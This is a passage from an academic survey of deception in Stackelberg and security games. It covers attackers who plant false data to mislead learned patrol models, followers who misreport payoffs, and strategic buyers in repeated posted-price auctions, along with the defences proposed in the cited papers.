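A single wasted attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 6 but raises it by 3 on every later attack, so he recovers the loss by the second later attack.

The danger is exaggerated in this game because she loses 100 if target 2 is attacked while she guards target 1, so she will move guards to avoid even a small chance of it. In the two-target game of the previous section, she loses the same amount from an unstopped attack on either target. There, an attacker can at most lower her coverage of target 1 from 0.75 to 0.625 by seeming careless, which raises his payoff from 0.75 to 1.125, compared with nearly 1.5 when he lied about his payoffs.

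### An attacker who stays in character

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues assume that the attacker picks a false λ and behaves according to it in both the learning and planning phases. In their example, the attacker attacks at random, so the defender fits λ = 0 and always guards target 2. The attacker then gets 4.5 on average and the defender gets −9.5.

He can do better with a less extreme lie. The researchers prove that his payoff rises with λ against any fixed patrol, so he should claim the highest λ that still makes her guard only target 2. At λ = 0.09 she still guards only target 2, and he attacks target 1 about 73% of the time. He gets 7.0 and she gets −14.3. In larger games, the researchers find a good lie by trying a grid of λ values, or by combining the two players' problems into one optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle.

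This kind of lie is useless in a zero-sum game. Whatever λ the attacker claims, the defender responds with the patrol that is worst for an attacker with that λ, and he gets no more than a rational attacker would get against her minimax patrol.

Their defence is a policy in the earlier sense. The defender divides the possible values of λ into intervals and commits to one patrol for each. Since the attacker's payoff rises with λ while the patrol stays the same, he will always claim the top of some interval, so she has only a finite number of lies to plan for. She can find a nearly optimal policy with mixed integer programs. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues report that in their simulations this drastically reduced her losses from deception.

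In the two-target game, the solution can be found by hand. The defender guards target 1 whatever λ she learns. The attacker then gets 1 if he is honest and less if he imitates any lower λ, so he is honest and she gets 10. But this policy does not use her data, and it works only because she knows that the attacker is really rational. If he really did choose targets at random, she would get −45 per attack.

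### One liar among many poachers

Rangers who find a snare usually can't tell who set it, so they fit one model to all the poachers. Nguyen, Sinha and He (2020), in *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, study what a single rational attacker can do if he controls only some of the recorded attacks. All the attackers have the same payoffs, which the defender knows. The others are honest but make mistakes, while the deceptive attacker stops pretending once the defender has planned her patrols.

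In the two-target game, suppose the defender guards each target half the time, and the other poachers make 45 attacks on target 1 and 5 on target 2. The rational attacker adds ten more.

| His ten attacks | Fitted λ | Her coverage of target 1 | His payoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on target 1 (honest) | 0.40 | 0.54 | 5.1 |
| All on target 2 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 7.3 |

He can reach any value of λ between these two, apart from the gaps that whole numbers of attacks leave, and none outside them.

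The liar's calculation is harder when there are many targets and several past patrols. His attacks change the fitted λ, which changes the defender's patrol and therefore his payoff, and there is no formula for the patrol in terms of the data. Nguyen, Sinha and He show that each λ has exactly one best patrol. They can then use the conditions that any best patrol must satisfy to work out how it responds to a small change in λ. Their algorithm starts with a set of false attacks and repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction raises the liar's payoff. It handles games with 200 targets in about ten minutes.

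The simulations used games with 40 targets. Each game had five random patrol strategies, with 50 honest attacks sampled against each, and every point on the charts is an average over more than 3,000 games. The deceptive attacker pushed the fitted λ down to a very small value. Under honest play, the estimate rose with his share of the attacks, because he is the most rational of the attackers. By deceiving, he earned much more than he did under honest play, and the defender earned much less. His advantage was greatest when the other attackers were close to random, and it grew with his share of the attacks. However, the objective counts only his payoff after the defender has planned. In the example, his ten false attacks lower his payoff by 60, and he needs 28 later attacks to make up the loss.

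The paper offers no defence, but *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021) does. Its defender assumes that one attacker is lying and that she knows what share of the attacks are his. For any true λ of the honest attackers, she can calculate the liar's best lie and the λ it would lead her to fit. A higher true λ never leads to a lower fitted one, so the true values that would have produced the λ she fitted form an interval, which she can find by searching. She then chooses the patrol that does best in the worst case within that interval.

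In the example the interval shrinks to a point, because the liar always wants the defender's estimate of λ to be as low as possible. She sees 45 attacks on target 1 and 15 on target 2, assumes that ten of the 15 are false, and recovers the others' true λ of 0.37. If she then plans for 50 attackers with that λ and ten rational attacks, she covers target 1 with probability 0.56. The liar gets 5.0, slightly less than he would have got by being honest.

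The correction can also be a mistake. If all ten of the rational attacker's attacks were honest, the other poachers made 35 attacks on target 1 and 15 on target 2, and their true λ is only 0.14. A defender who still applies the correction loses about 2.3 per attack compared with the best patrol.

Small samples cause another problem, since the frequencies observed in 50 attacks may differ a lot from the probabilities that produced them. Butler and colleagues repeat the search with many random draws and keep a range wide enough to cover every interval they find. They report that in simulations the defender did significantly better, and the lying attacker worse, even when the range was wide.

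### Lying over several rounds

PAWS does not learn once and stop. Rangers patrol, collect snares, refit the model and patrol again. Nguyen and Sinha (2022), in *The Art of Manipulation*, model this loop with an attacker who makes up to K attacks in each of T steps. At step t the defender fits her model to everything that happened in earlier steps and plays the best patrol against it. At the first step she has no data, so she might play her SSE strategy. If z_{t,n} is the number of attacks on target n at step t, the attacker maximises

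Σ_t Σ_n z_{t,n} · u^a(c_{t,n}, n)

where the coverages c_{t,n} depend on his own earlier attacks. Unlike the liar among the poachers, he has to pay for his lies.

The two-target game illustrates this with four steps of 50 attacks each. The attacker splits his attacks evenly at the first step and is honest after that, though this may not be his best plan.

| Step | Her coverage of target 1 | His attacks on targets 1 and 2 | His average payoff | Her average payoff | λ she fits afterwards |
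|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25, 25 | 0.5 | −45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 50, 0 | 10 | −20 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 50, 0 | 5.0 | −3.3 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 50, 0 | 4.0 | about 0 | |

The attacker averages 4.9 per attack instead of the 1 he would get by being honest. He gives up very little in the first step because the defender is guarding target 1 so heavily that he barely prefers it. After that, his honest attacks gradually correct her estimate, and her patrols recover.

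To look for the best plan in the general case, Nguyen and Sinha treat the numbers of attacks as continuous and improve the whole plan in small steps. One more attack on a target gives the attacker an immediate payoff and also changes every later patrol. The effect on patrols is hard to calculate because the attack alters the fitted parameters, which alter the next patrol, which becomes part of the data for the next fit. Nguyen and Sinha calculate it by simulating the defender's optimisation one small step at a time and tracking how each step would change if the attacks were slightly different. The method finds only local optima, so they run it from several starting points and keep the best plan.

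The attacker must assume something about how the defender learns. Nguyen and Sinha test three models. The first is quantal response. The second, SUQR, replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty. The third, SHARP, also adjusts for how people perceive probabilities. They try all nine combinations of what the attacker assumes and what the defender uses, over 60 random games with K = 50 and enough guards for half the targets. With 12 targets and four steps, an attacker who assumes quantal response gets these average payoffs per step:

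| The defender actually uses | His payoff |
|---|---|
| Quantal response | 1.03 |
| SUQR | 0.41 |
| SHARP | 0.20 |
| (Honest play) | 0.03 |

So a lie designed for the wrong model still helps the attacker, though much less. Nguyen and Sinha found one exception, an attacker who prepared for SHARP, the most complex model, but faced a defender using quantal response. With 12 targets, he did worse than if he had been honest. They conclude that an attacker who doesn't know the defender's model should assume a simple one.

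The defender lost significantly whether or not the attacker had guessed her model. But part of her loss may come from fitting a model that assumes mistakes to an attacker who makes none, because in the baseline with an honest attacker, both players play the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE).

The attacker gained less from deception per step over eight steps than over four, because late attacks hardly change an estimate based on a long record. He also gained less from it when the defender could guard only 30% of the targets, since honest attacks gain him more when there are fewer guards, and he loses more by wasting attacks on misleading her. Nguyen and Sinha leave the defence to future work.

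### A defender who expects to be misled

The defender in that model never suspects deception. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had already studied a defender who does, in a simpler setting. The attacker there is always rational, and only he knows his type. The defender knows the probability of each type and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every attack. In the main model, the two sides move at the same time in each round, so she doesn't commit first.

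In the computed equilibrium, the attacker lies as much as benefits him, and the defender accounts for this when she interprets his attacks. Her best defence is to give that evidence less weight, because she can learn little from an attack that both types of attacker might make for different reasons.

In games with two types and two rounds, the researchers measured how often the attacker lied by passing up his best target in the first round, averaging 220 random games per point. He lied most when the defender was unsure of his type beforehand, and less when she was nearly certain of either type. He lied more when there were more targets, and less when she had nearly enough guards to cover them all.

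They then compared three cases in three-round games with five targets. When the attacker lied and the defender assumed he was honest, he gained a great deal and she lost a great deal compared with a game in which he was honest. Both effects were drastically smaller when she allowed for the lies. Allowing for them takes a lot of computation, though, and solving a three-round game with only five targets took more than 24 minutes.

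They also have one result for a defender who does commit first. With two targets, two types and one guard, and with positive rewards and negative penalties for both sides, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker always attacks his best target. The first poaching game meets these conditions. But this result offers the defender limited reassurance, because she may learn nothing from an honest attacker. At x = 1/2, for example, both types of poacher are willing to attack area 1.

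Kinsey describes a later paper by Nguyen, Butler and Xu that solves a repeated game in which the attacker imitates another type throughout. The exact solution grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so they also let the defender remember only recent rounds and look only a little way ahead. This defender still did significantly better than one who ignored deception.

### Whether anyone has done this

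All of these gains and losses come from simulated games, mostly with random payoffs and an optimisation program as the attacker. The attacker knows the defender's payoffs and past patrol probabilities, and usually how she learns. Nguyen and Yadav (2023), in *The Risk of Attacker Behavioral Learning*, relax these assumptions about his knowledge by studying an attacker who imitates a behaviour model under uncertainty. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) also combines quantal response with deception, but according to its subtitle the deception is meant to protect against a wrong model of the attacker.

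None of these papers reports an experiment in which people tried to mislead a patrol model, or a field record of poachers or smugglers doing so. Kinsey's survey doesn't mention one either. Nguyen and Sinha note that researchers have validated all three behaviour models in experiments with human subjects and applied them in real settings, but that work didn't set out to test whether people would plant false data.

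Butler and colleagues cite experiments with simple games in which most people reason only a step or two ahead, which bears on how likely such lies are. A poacher who plants false data must reason two steps ahead, because he has to work out what an unsuspecting defender will conclude from his attacks. He must also be willing to take a loss to weaken the patrols, while every other poacher benefits without sharing that loss.

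If some poachers were setting snares to mislead rangers, it would be hard to detect this from field records. A snare in a poor spot may be a mistake, an attempt to mislead or the work of someone who knows the area better than the rangers do. If the rangers can't tell whose snare it is, they can't check whether the same person later set snares in better places.

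## Followers who do not know the leader's payoffs, and games with many moves

All the lies so far depend on the follower knowing the leader's payoffs. Chen and colleagues show that a follower who starts out knowing nothing about them can still find his best lie, so a leader may not be able to protect herself by keeping her payoffs secret.

In Chen and colleagues' model, the follower claims a payoff table, the leader commits to her best strategy against it, and the follower observes the commitment and then claims a different table. The leader treats every claim as coming from a new person. Chen and colleagues have in mind online platforms, where one user can open many accounts and fill in each profile differently.

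### Finding her limit

The game below is the same as the earlier game with the option of walking away, except that the leader now gets 0.3 if the follower chooses column 2 against row 1. The follower's true outside option, a, is still 0.2.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0.3, a |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 0, a |

As before, the leader plays row 1 with probability x. If the follower is honest, she commits to x = 0.8, which gives him a payoff of 0.2. He wants a much lower x, but if he demands too much, she will prefer to play row 1 for certain and let him walk away. He doesn't know how much he can demand, so he tries different claims about his payoffs.

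| Outside option he claims | Highest x he would accept | Her commitment | His true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5/7 | 2/7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 7/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 or 1 | 0.7 or 0.2 |

Her commitment jumps to 1 when he will accept only 1/4, so her limit lies between 1/4 and 1/3. After five claims he knows it is exactly 3/10, which is also her maximin value M. He loses nothing by experimenting here, since even his failed claims give him the 0.2 he would get by being honest.

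The fractions in the second column come from the Stern–Brocot tree, an arrangement of all fractions that starts with the simplest ones. Chen and colleagues search this tree because they want exact answers, and halving the interval would approach 3/10 without ever reaching it.

At the last claim, the leader is indifferent between two commitments, and the follower may see either. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by letting him ask whether a particular outcome is an SSE of the game with a particular false table. If both outcomes are SSEs, he knows that the leader values them equally. Their paper leaves open what he can do if he sees only the commitment she happens to choose.

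### Larger games

With two rows, the follower only needs to know which row the leader prefers against each column. He finds out by claiming that the column is always his best choice and watching which row she plays. With more rows, he also needs to know how much she dislikes each of the other rows.

Suppose the game has a third row, which gives the leader 0.5 in column 1 and 0 in column 2. The follower claims payoffs that make him accept column 1 only if she moves at least 0.3 of her probability from row 1 to row 2, or at least 0.3 to row 3, or a corresponding mix of the two. She moves it to row 3, which gives her 0.85 instead of the 0.7 she would get by moving it to row 2. He then lowers the amount he demands for row 2 until she is indifferent between the two options, which happens at 0.15. Moving a given amount of probability to row 2 therefore lowers her payoff by twice as much as moving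 it to row 3.

This works because the follower can threaten to walk away, which gives the leader at most 0.3. In general, he needs such a threat for each column he investigates, and Chen and colleagues call it a cover. If he knew her payoffs, he could claim that his own were the negatives of hers. Since he doesn't, he starts with the columns for which a simple threat is enough and uses what he learns about them to build the harder threats.

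The algorithm has three steps:

1. For each column, learn how her payoff changes with her strategy, as in the three-row example.
2. Compare the columns with each other. For each pair, he looks for false tables under which an outcome in one column and an outcome in the other are both SSEs, so that she must value them equally. Two such comparisons give two linear equations, which put the columns on a common scale.
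3. Build a substitute for her payoff table, use it to find her limit in each column, and solve the linear programs that give him his best lie.

Chen and colleagues prove that the number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in the number of bits needed to write down her payoffs.

He never learns her exact payoffs. If all of them doubled, or rose by 1, she would make the same commitments, so no query could reveal the difference. In some columns he learns even less. In the two-row game, she gets 0 from row 2 if he walks away, but she would make the same commitments if that payoff were any number below 0.3. He can't make her accept an outcome worth less than M, so he never sees her choose row 2 when he is going to walk away. He doesn't need to know that payoff either, because he can only induce an outcome where he walks away if she plays row 1 for certain.

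The same is true of columns that always give the leader a high payoff. The follower can't put them on the common scale, but they are useless as threats, so the algorithm assigns them an arbitrary high number.

### Games with several moves

So far the follower has made one choice after one commitment. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) studies games in which the players take turns and both see every move. Each game is a tree in which each branching point belongs to one player and each ending gives both players a payoff. The leader commits to what she will do at each of her points. The follower, who this time knows her payoffs, claims false payoffs for the endings.

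For example, a seller has one item, which is worth 3 to a buyer. The buyer first decides whether to go to her shop or to a rival, where he would gain 0.5. If he goes to the rival, she sells the item to someone else for 2. If he comes to her shop, she charges either 3 or 1, and he buys or leaves.

| How the game ends | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| He goes to the rival | 2 | 0.5 |
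| He comes in, the price is 3, he buys | 3 | 0 |
| He comes in, the price is 1, he buys | 1 | 2 |
| He comes in and leaves without buying | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that the leader can only commit to a fixed price, which Chen, Deng and Li call a pure commitment. If the follower is honest, she commits to a price of 3, he goes to the rival, and she gets 2.

To find her maximin value M, we work backwards through the tree, taking the highest value at each of her decision points and the lowest at each of his. He can leave at either price, so coming in is worth 0 to her in the worst case, and M is 0. Under pure commitment, the rule from single-move games still holds, and Chen, Deng and Li prove that he can induce any ending that gives her at least M. So he chooses the ending he likes best, which is buying at 1.

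To do this he has to lie about two things. He claims the item is worth only 2 to him, so he would refuse to pay 3, and that going to the rival is worth −1, perhaps because the trip is long. She now expects him to come in whatever she does and to buy only at 1, so she commits to 1. She gets 1 and he gets 2. If he lied only about the item, she would commit to 3 and let him go to the rival. If he lied only about the rival, she would commit to 3 and expect him to come in and pay it.

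### When she can randomise

A behavioural commitment lets the leader choose probabilities at each of her decision points. The seller can promise to charge 3 with probability q and 1 otherwise. An honest buyer comes in if 2(1 − q) is at least 0.5, so the seller chooses q = 3/4 and gets 2.5 on average.

The table compares this game with a version, with M = 2, in which the buyer must pay whatever price the seller charges once he comes in. Each cell gives the seller's payoff, then the buyer's.

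| | Honest buyer | Best lie |
|---|---|---|
| **He must pay, fixed price** | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| **He must pay, random price** | 2.5, 0.5 | 2, 1 |
| **He may leave, fixed price** | 2, 0.5 | 1, 2 |
| **He may leave, random price** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 2 |

In the version where he must pay, lying gains him nothing against a fixed price. If she randomises, he can claim that the rival is worth 1 to him, and she lowers q to 1/2. Chen, Deng and Li prove that the follower's best lie gains him at least as much when the leader can randomise as when she can't. He can still induce any outcome he could under pure commitment, as well as some mixtures.

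Unlike in single-move games, however, he can't induce every mixture that gives her at least M. Suppose that he may leave, and that he wants her to charge each price half the time while he buys at both. This gives her 2, which is above M = 0, and he can make her do it by threatening to go to the rival if q is any higher. But if her other customer would pay 2.5, she would rather he left, so his only remaining threat is to leave after he sees the price. If he would buy at 3, she always charges 3, and if he wouldn't, she charges 1.

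In a single-move game, he sees her probabilities but not the row she draws, so his response can punish her for using one row too often. In a tree he responds to the move she actually made. Chen, Deng and Li therefore state the condition branch by branch. A lottery over endings in which the follower makes no random choices is inducible in the following cases:

- **If the leader moves first**, every branch she uses must give her the same payoff, which must be at least M. What happens within each of those branches must also be inducible in that branch alone.
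- **If the follower moves first**, her payoff must be at least the lowest maximin value among the branches he doesn't take. Otherwise, what happens in the branch he does take must be inducible in that branch alone.

### Computing a lie for a whole tree

In principle, the follower could turn the tree into a payoff table and use the method for single-move games, but the table needs a row for every combination of choices the leader could make. If the leader has two choices at each of only 20 points in the tree, that is over a million rows.

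Chen, Deng and Li avoid this by proving that he never needs a mixture of more than two endings. Each ending can be plotted as a point with the leader's payoff on one axis and the follower's on the other, and the mixtures fill the polygon around these points. For any mixture of three or more endings, some point on one of the polygon's sides is at least as good for both players, and each side connects two endings. He can therefore check the endings in pairs, which takes time that grows with the number of branching points times the square of the number of endings. Under pure commitment, a single pass through the tree is enough.

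If he insists that the outcome be the only SSE, the problem is still easy to compute, but he may lose much more than is usual in a single-move game. In one example, his best lie gives him 1.5, but his best lie with a unique outcome can give him an arbitrarily low payoff, depending on one number in the tree. In other games he loses almost nothing. For example, if his best lie leads to a mixture of two endings that the leader values differently, he can shift the mixture slightly in her favour. When the buyer must pay, he can claim that the rival is worth 0.98 instead of 1. She then charges 3 with probability 0.51 and gets 2.02, strictly more than the 2 she would get from her other customer.

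### What the follower still needs

In both settings the lie is easy to compute, so deceiving a leader in practice is hard for other reasons. Chen and colleagues contrast their result with the exponentially many queries that a leader may need to learn a follower's responses. The comparison favors the follower, because each of his queries is a complete payoff table, and the leader answers it by solving her whole problem. This is realistic if he can type his claims into a profile. But a poacher has to convey each claim through his attacks, so each of his queries takes as long as the defender needs to learn one type. In a game where that takes exponentially many rounds, even a polynomial number of queries would take him exponentially long.

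The follower also has to observe the leader's commitments accurately. In the first example this is easy, since he only has to tell x = 0.3 from x = 1. When the alternatives are closer together, he has to estimate probabilities from her actions, and estimating a probability of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,100 observations.

Most importantly, the leader has to keep treating the follower as a stranger for his deception to work. A user who changes his profile five times on one account gives her a reason to doubt all five versions, and a platform that checks identities makes new accounts harder to open. If he can't get new identities, she can compare his false claims and see that they don't fit a single payoff table.

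A later result also suggests that keeping her payoffs secret can protect the leader in some settings. In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, the leader and follower play repeatedly and both learn as they play. A follower who observes only his own rewards does best by choosing his best response in every round, while one who also knows the leader's rewards can gain by manipulating what she learns. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because their follower can start again with a new table whenever he likes and see her best commitment to it.

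Neither paper by Chen and colleagues covers a follower who has to discover the leader's payoffs in a game with several moves. The buyer had to know that the seller could get 2 from someone else, and he had to tell two lies that worked only together. Chen, Deng and Li also restrict their results to games in which both players see every move. If some moves are hidden, the leader may be unable to compute her best commitment efficiently even when the follower is honest, and they leave open what the follower's best lie is in such games.

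They also consider a leader who can lie about her own payoffs. If both players announce payoff tables, one equilibrium is for the leader to announce her true payoffs and the follower to announce the false table that benefits him most. Given his false table, she can do no better than optimise against it using her real payoffs. They leave the search for a better countermeasure to future work.

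## Patient followers in repeated dealings

An attacker who plants false data gives up payoff now to get weaker patrols later, so the value of his lie depends on how patient he is. Game theorists measure patience with a discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies each further round's payoff. At g = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 to him if it comes next round and 0.81 if it comes the round after. The same number can describe a follower who doesn't mind waiting but who leaves after each round with probability 1 − g. Either way, a payoff of 1 in every round from now on is worth

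H = 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

H is the follower's horizon. It is 10 at g = 0.9 and 100 at g = 0.99.

### A buyer who refuses good prices

In the simplest case, a seller offers the same buyer one item per round at a price she chooses, and learns what he is willing to pay from whether he accepts. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this case with the exchanges that sell advertising space on web pages in mind. Many of those auctions attract only one bidder, so the seller's minimum price alone determines what he pays, and the same advertiser may return thousands of times a day.

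Suppose a seller uses a standard no-regret algorithm, and the buyer values each item at 0.9 but accepts only prices of 0.1 or less. Higher prices earn nothing, so the algorithm settles near 0.1. It has low regret by the usual measure, because 0.1 was the best fixed price against those responses. Amin and colleagues call this guarantee "fairly useless". They measure the seller's regret against what she would have earned by offering the best fixed price to an honest buyer. By that measure, she loses about 0.8 per round in this example.

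This kind of lying probably happens. Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky, which found evidence that bidders for search advertising behaved strategically and that this lowered the seller's revenue.

### When the buyer is as patient as the seller

Suppose the buyer's value is either 1 or 0.5, and he buys when he is indifferent. The seller offers 0.6 once. If he accepts, she charges 1 from then on, and if he refuses, she charges 0.5. A buyer with a value of 1 who refuses gives up 0.4 once and gains 0.5 in every later round. If he doesn't discount, one later round is enough to repay him. With 1,000 later rounds, she would have to give him 500 up front to make honesty worthwhile, and knowing his value would earn her only 500 more.

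Amin and colleagues prove that if the buyer doesn't discount future rounds, no algorithm can earn the seller more per round, on average, than she could get by selling once to a buyer whose value she doesn't know. The buyer knows the algorithm, so for each value he might have, there is a best sequence of responses, which leads to certain prices and purchases. A buyer with one value can always imitate a buyer with another. The algorithm therefore amounts to a menu of outcomes from which each buyer picks the one he likes best, and the seller could have offered the same menu in a single sale.

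In a single sale to a buyer whose value she doesn't know, a seller can limit her average shortfall from that value to 1/e (about 0.37) by drawing a price p at random between 1/e and 1, with density 1/p. No other rule has a smaller worst case. Amin and colleagues use a cruder bound on this single-sale loss to show that, over repeated sales, her regret is at least H/12 for some buyer, where H is the number of rounds discounted at the buyer's rate. If the buyer doesn't discount, H is simply the number of rounds T, so her average loss per round can stay at 1/12 or more however long she learns.

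The seller can still learn the buyer's value quickly if she draws every price at random, regardless of his responses. He then has no reason to lie. But she can't use what she learns, because he would respond differently if he expected her to use it.

### Making refusals expensive

A seller can do better if the buyer is less patient than she is. In advertising, the buyers are plausibly less patient, because an advertiser wants to reach people who have just looked at his product, and an advertisement for a film is worth little long after its release.

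Amin and colleagues' simplest algorithm starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by a number slightly below 1 after each refusal, and never raises it. The table shows the results over 10,000 rounds with a buyer whose value is always 0.5, if each refusal lowers the price by about 1%. A seller who knew the buyer's value would earn 5,000.

| Buyer | Refusals before he accepts | Price from then on | Seller's regret |
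|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70 | 0.498 | 52 |
| g = 0.9 | 79 | 0.456 | 480 |
| g = 0.99 | 139 | 0.251 | 2,527 |

The impatient buyer holds out for only nine more rounds than an honest one, while the patient buyer gets the price down to half his value. Amin and colleagues prove that the seller's regret grows at most like H·√T, so the seller's average loss per round shrinks towards 0 if the buyer's horizon H stays fixed while T grows.

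The seller uses a different algorithm when the buyer's value changes from round to round. It works in phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, the seller first tests every price for a number of rounds set in advance and then charges the price that earned the most in the tests. The buyer has no reason to lie after the tests, because those responses don't affect later prices. To mislead the seller during the tests, he has to refuse a good price many times, and longer phases have more tests.

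Suppose that the seller tests prices of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, in that order, and that the buyer always values the item at 0.95. If he is honest, she charges 0.75. To make her charge 0.5 instead, he must refuse 0.75 in more than a third of its tests, and each refusal costs him 0.2. In a phase of 256 rounds, with 16 tests per price, he has to refuse six times. At g = 0.9, those refusals cost him 1.8, valued at the moment the tests end, and the lower price is then worth 2.5 to him, so he lies. In a phase of 512 rounds, he has to refuse eight times at a cost of 2.6, so he is honest. He therefore lies only during the first 510 rounds. At g = 0.99, he lies until the phases reach 65,536 rounds.

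More tests deter lies better but cost the seller more when the buyer is honest. If she tests each price for about L^α rounds in a phase of length L, with α between 0 and 1, her regret is at most of order T^α + H^(1/α), ignoring logarithms.

### Better pricing bounds

Later researchers improved both results. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proves that regret grows at least as fast as √T for a broad family of algorithms that only lower their prices. It also gives an algorithm that deters the buyer from refusing prices below his value and has regret within a factor of about log T of the lower bound. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions with strategic buyer* (2017) gives an algorithm that never lowers its price, so a refusal can at most stop the price from rising. For a buyer who discounts future gains and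 has a fixed value, its regret grows like log log T, the slowest possible rate.

These rates hide how regret depends on the buyer's patience. Haghtalab and colleagues compare algorithms by both T and H:

| Buyer's value | Algorithm | Order of the seller's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Amin and colleagues | H·√T |
| Fixed | Best earlier algorithm in the comparison, from 2017 | H·log H·log log T |
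| Fixed | Haghtalab and colleagues | log T + H·log H |
| Fixed | Lower bound for any algorithm | log log T + H |
| Varies | Amin and colleagues | T^α + H^(1/α), ignoring logarithms |
| Varies | Haghtalab and colleagues | √T + H, ignoring logarithms |

When the buyer's value is fixed, the 2017 algorithm is better against a very impatient buyer, and Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm is better once H is larger than about log T. In the latter, the seller keeps an interval that must contain the buyer's value and tests its midpoint. She then charges a price just below the interval for many rounds before testing again. The buyer accepts that price because refusing gains him nothing, so she earns money while she waits. As the interval shrinks, the waiting price gets closer to his value, and she loses less in each round of waiting.

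### Waiting before using what she learns

Haghtalab and colleagues apply the same idea to Stackelberg games in general. The leader commits to ignoring each response for D rounds, so what the follower does in this round can't affect her strategy until D rounds later. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so a lie can gain him at most 1 in each round after that. Discounted to the present, the total gain is at most

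g^D + g^(D+1) + g^(D+2) + … = g^D/(1 − g)

The follower will therefore never choose a response that lowers his payoff by more than this amount. The table shows how long the leader has to wait to ensure he never gives up more than 0.01 to mislead her.

| Discount factor g | Horizon H | Delay D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 |

(Haghtalab and colleagues use a simpler formula, H·ln(H/0.01), which gives 70 rounds at g = 0.9 and 922 at g = 0.99.)

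These delays can be very long. If a defender changes her patrols once a week and a smuggler expects to stay in business for about 100 weeks, she would have to wait more than 17 years to use what she learned from him. Waiting would make sense only if she expected similar smugglers to replace him. The model allows for this, because its follower may leave and be replaced by someone from the same population.

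The seller needs a shorter delay if she knows more about what a lie is worth to the buyer. When she tested a price of 0.6, refusing cost him 0.4 and gained him 0.5 per round. A delay of 24 rounds is enough to make him honest at g = 0.9, but she needs 481 rounds at g = 0.99. She charges 0.5 while she waits, so if his value is 1, waiting costs her 11.5 in the first case and 240 in the second. If he did not discount future gains, no delay would make him honest.

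The follower can still tell small lies. In the two-by-two game where the leader plays Up with probability p, he gets 1 − 2p more from Right than from Left. If she has limited his lies to 0.01, he may misreport his choice when p is between 0.495 and 0.505. She can stay out of that range by playing p = 0.49, which lowers her payoff by only 0.01.

In games with many actions, small lies are harder to handle because the follower can lie at any point near a boundary between two responses. Most earlier methods separately map the region of leader strategies that leads to each response, and they can go badly wrong. For security games, Haghtalab and colleagues found a way to avoid mapping these regions. They consider coverages that waste no guards on targets the attacker wouldn't choose. Among these, the best coverage for the defender also leaves the attacker with the lowest payoff.

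This means every attack gives her useful information. If he attacks target i when its coverage is c_i, her best strategy must cover i with probability at least c_i, since otherwise he could do better against that strategy than against the one she just played. If he may be lying slightly, she lowers that minimum by a small margin. She repeatedly plays the centre of the set of strategies that meet all the minimums so far. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets n, while the method of Peng and colleagues needed about n³.

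### What the delay costs her

While she waits, the leader can run D separate copies of a learning algorithm, each using every D-th round, so that every copy has received its last response by the time it is used again. But each copy has to learn from scratch, so her regret can be up to D times as large.

The leader can usually do better by testing one strategy and then playing the best strategy she knows until the result is available. In security games, this gives a regret of order n·(log T + H), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, so the followers' patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. In general Stackelberg games, Haghtalab and colleagues' bound is still multiplied by H. They also study a classifier that learns from people who change their features to get a better result. Its regret is of order H^(1/4)·T^(3/4), so a horizon of 100 makes the bound about three times as large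 as a horizon of 1.

The leader needs to know g to choose the delay. If she doesn't know it, she can run several searches at once with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and rely on the range of strategies that the slower searches agree on. This increases her loss by roughly another factor of log T.

The leader also has to keep her promise to wait. Once she has seen an honest response, she would rather use it immediately, and a follower who expects her to do that will lie. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a third party that imposes the delay by controlling when the leader sees the responses. A platform that releases its data in batches could do this, but a defender who watches the attacks herself would have to convince attackers that she isn't using what she sees.

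### A limited budget for lying

*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* limits how much the follower can distort his actions and lets him be as patient as the leader. One way to picture its model is as a shared job of size s, which only the follower knows. He does an amount v of the work and the leader does u. Their costs are

leader: (s − u − v)² + 2u² + βv²

follower: (s − u − v)² + v²

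Both want the job done, and each would rather the other did more of it, although the leader also bears a cost β for the follower's work. She announces in advance how much she will do for each amount that he does. The rule depends on her estimate z of the size of the job. With β = 1.5, it is

u = (z − v)/3

If z is correct, the follower's best response leads to exactly the division of work that she would choose if she controlled both of them. But he would like her to think that the job is three times its real size. She would then do all of it, and he would do nothing. For a job of size 1:

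| Her estimate z | His work | Her work | Her cost | His cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

She estimates the size from his work, which she observes with random error. To mislead her, he adds a distortion m to the amount that would be best for him in that round. His cost per round, apart from a constant due to the noise, is then

(13/9)·m² + (1/13)·(z − 3s)²

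The first part is what the distortion costs him now, and the second falls as her estimate approaches 3s.

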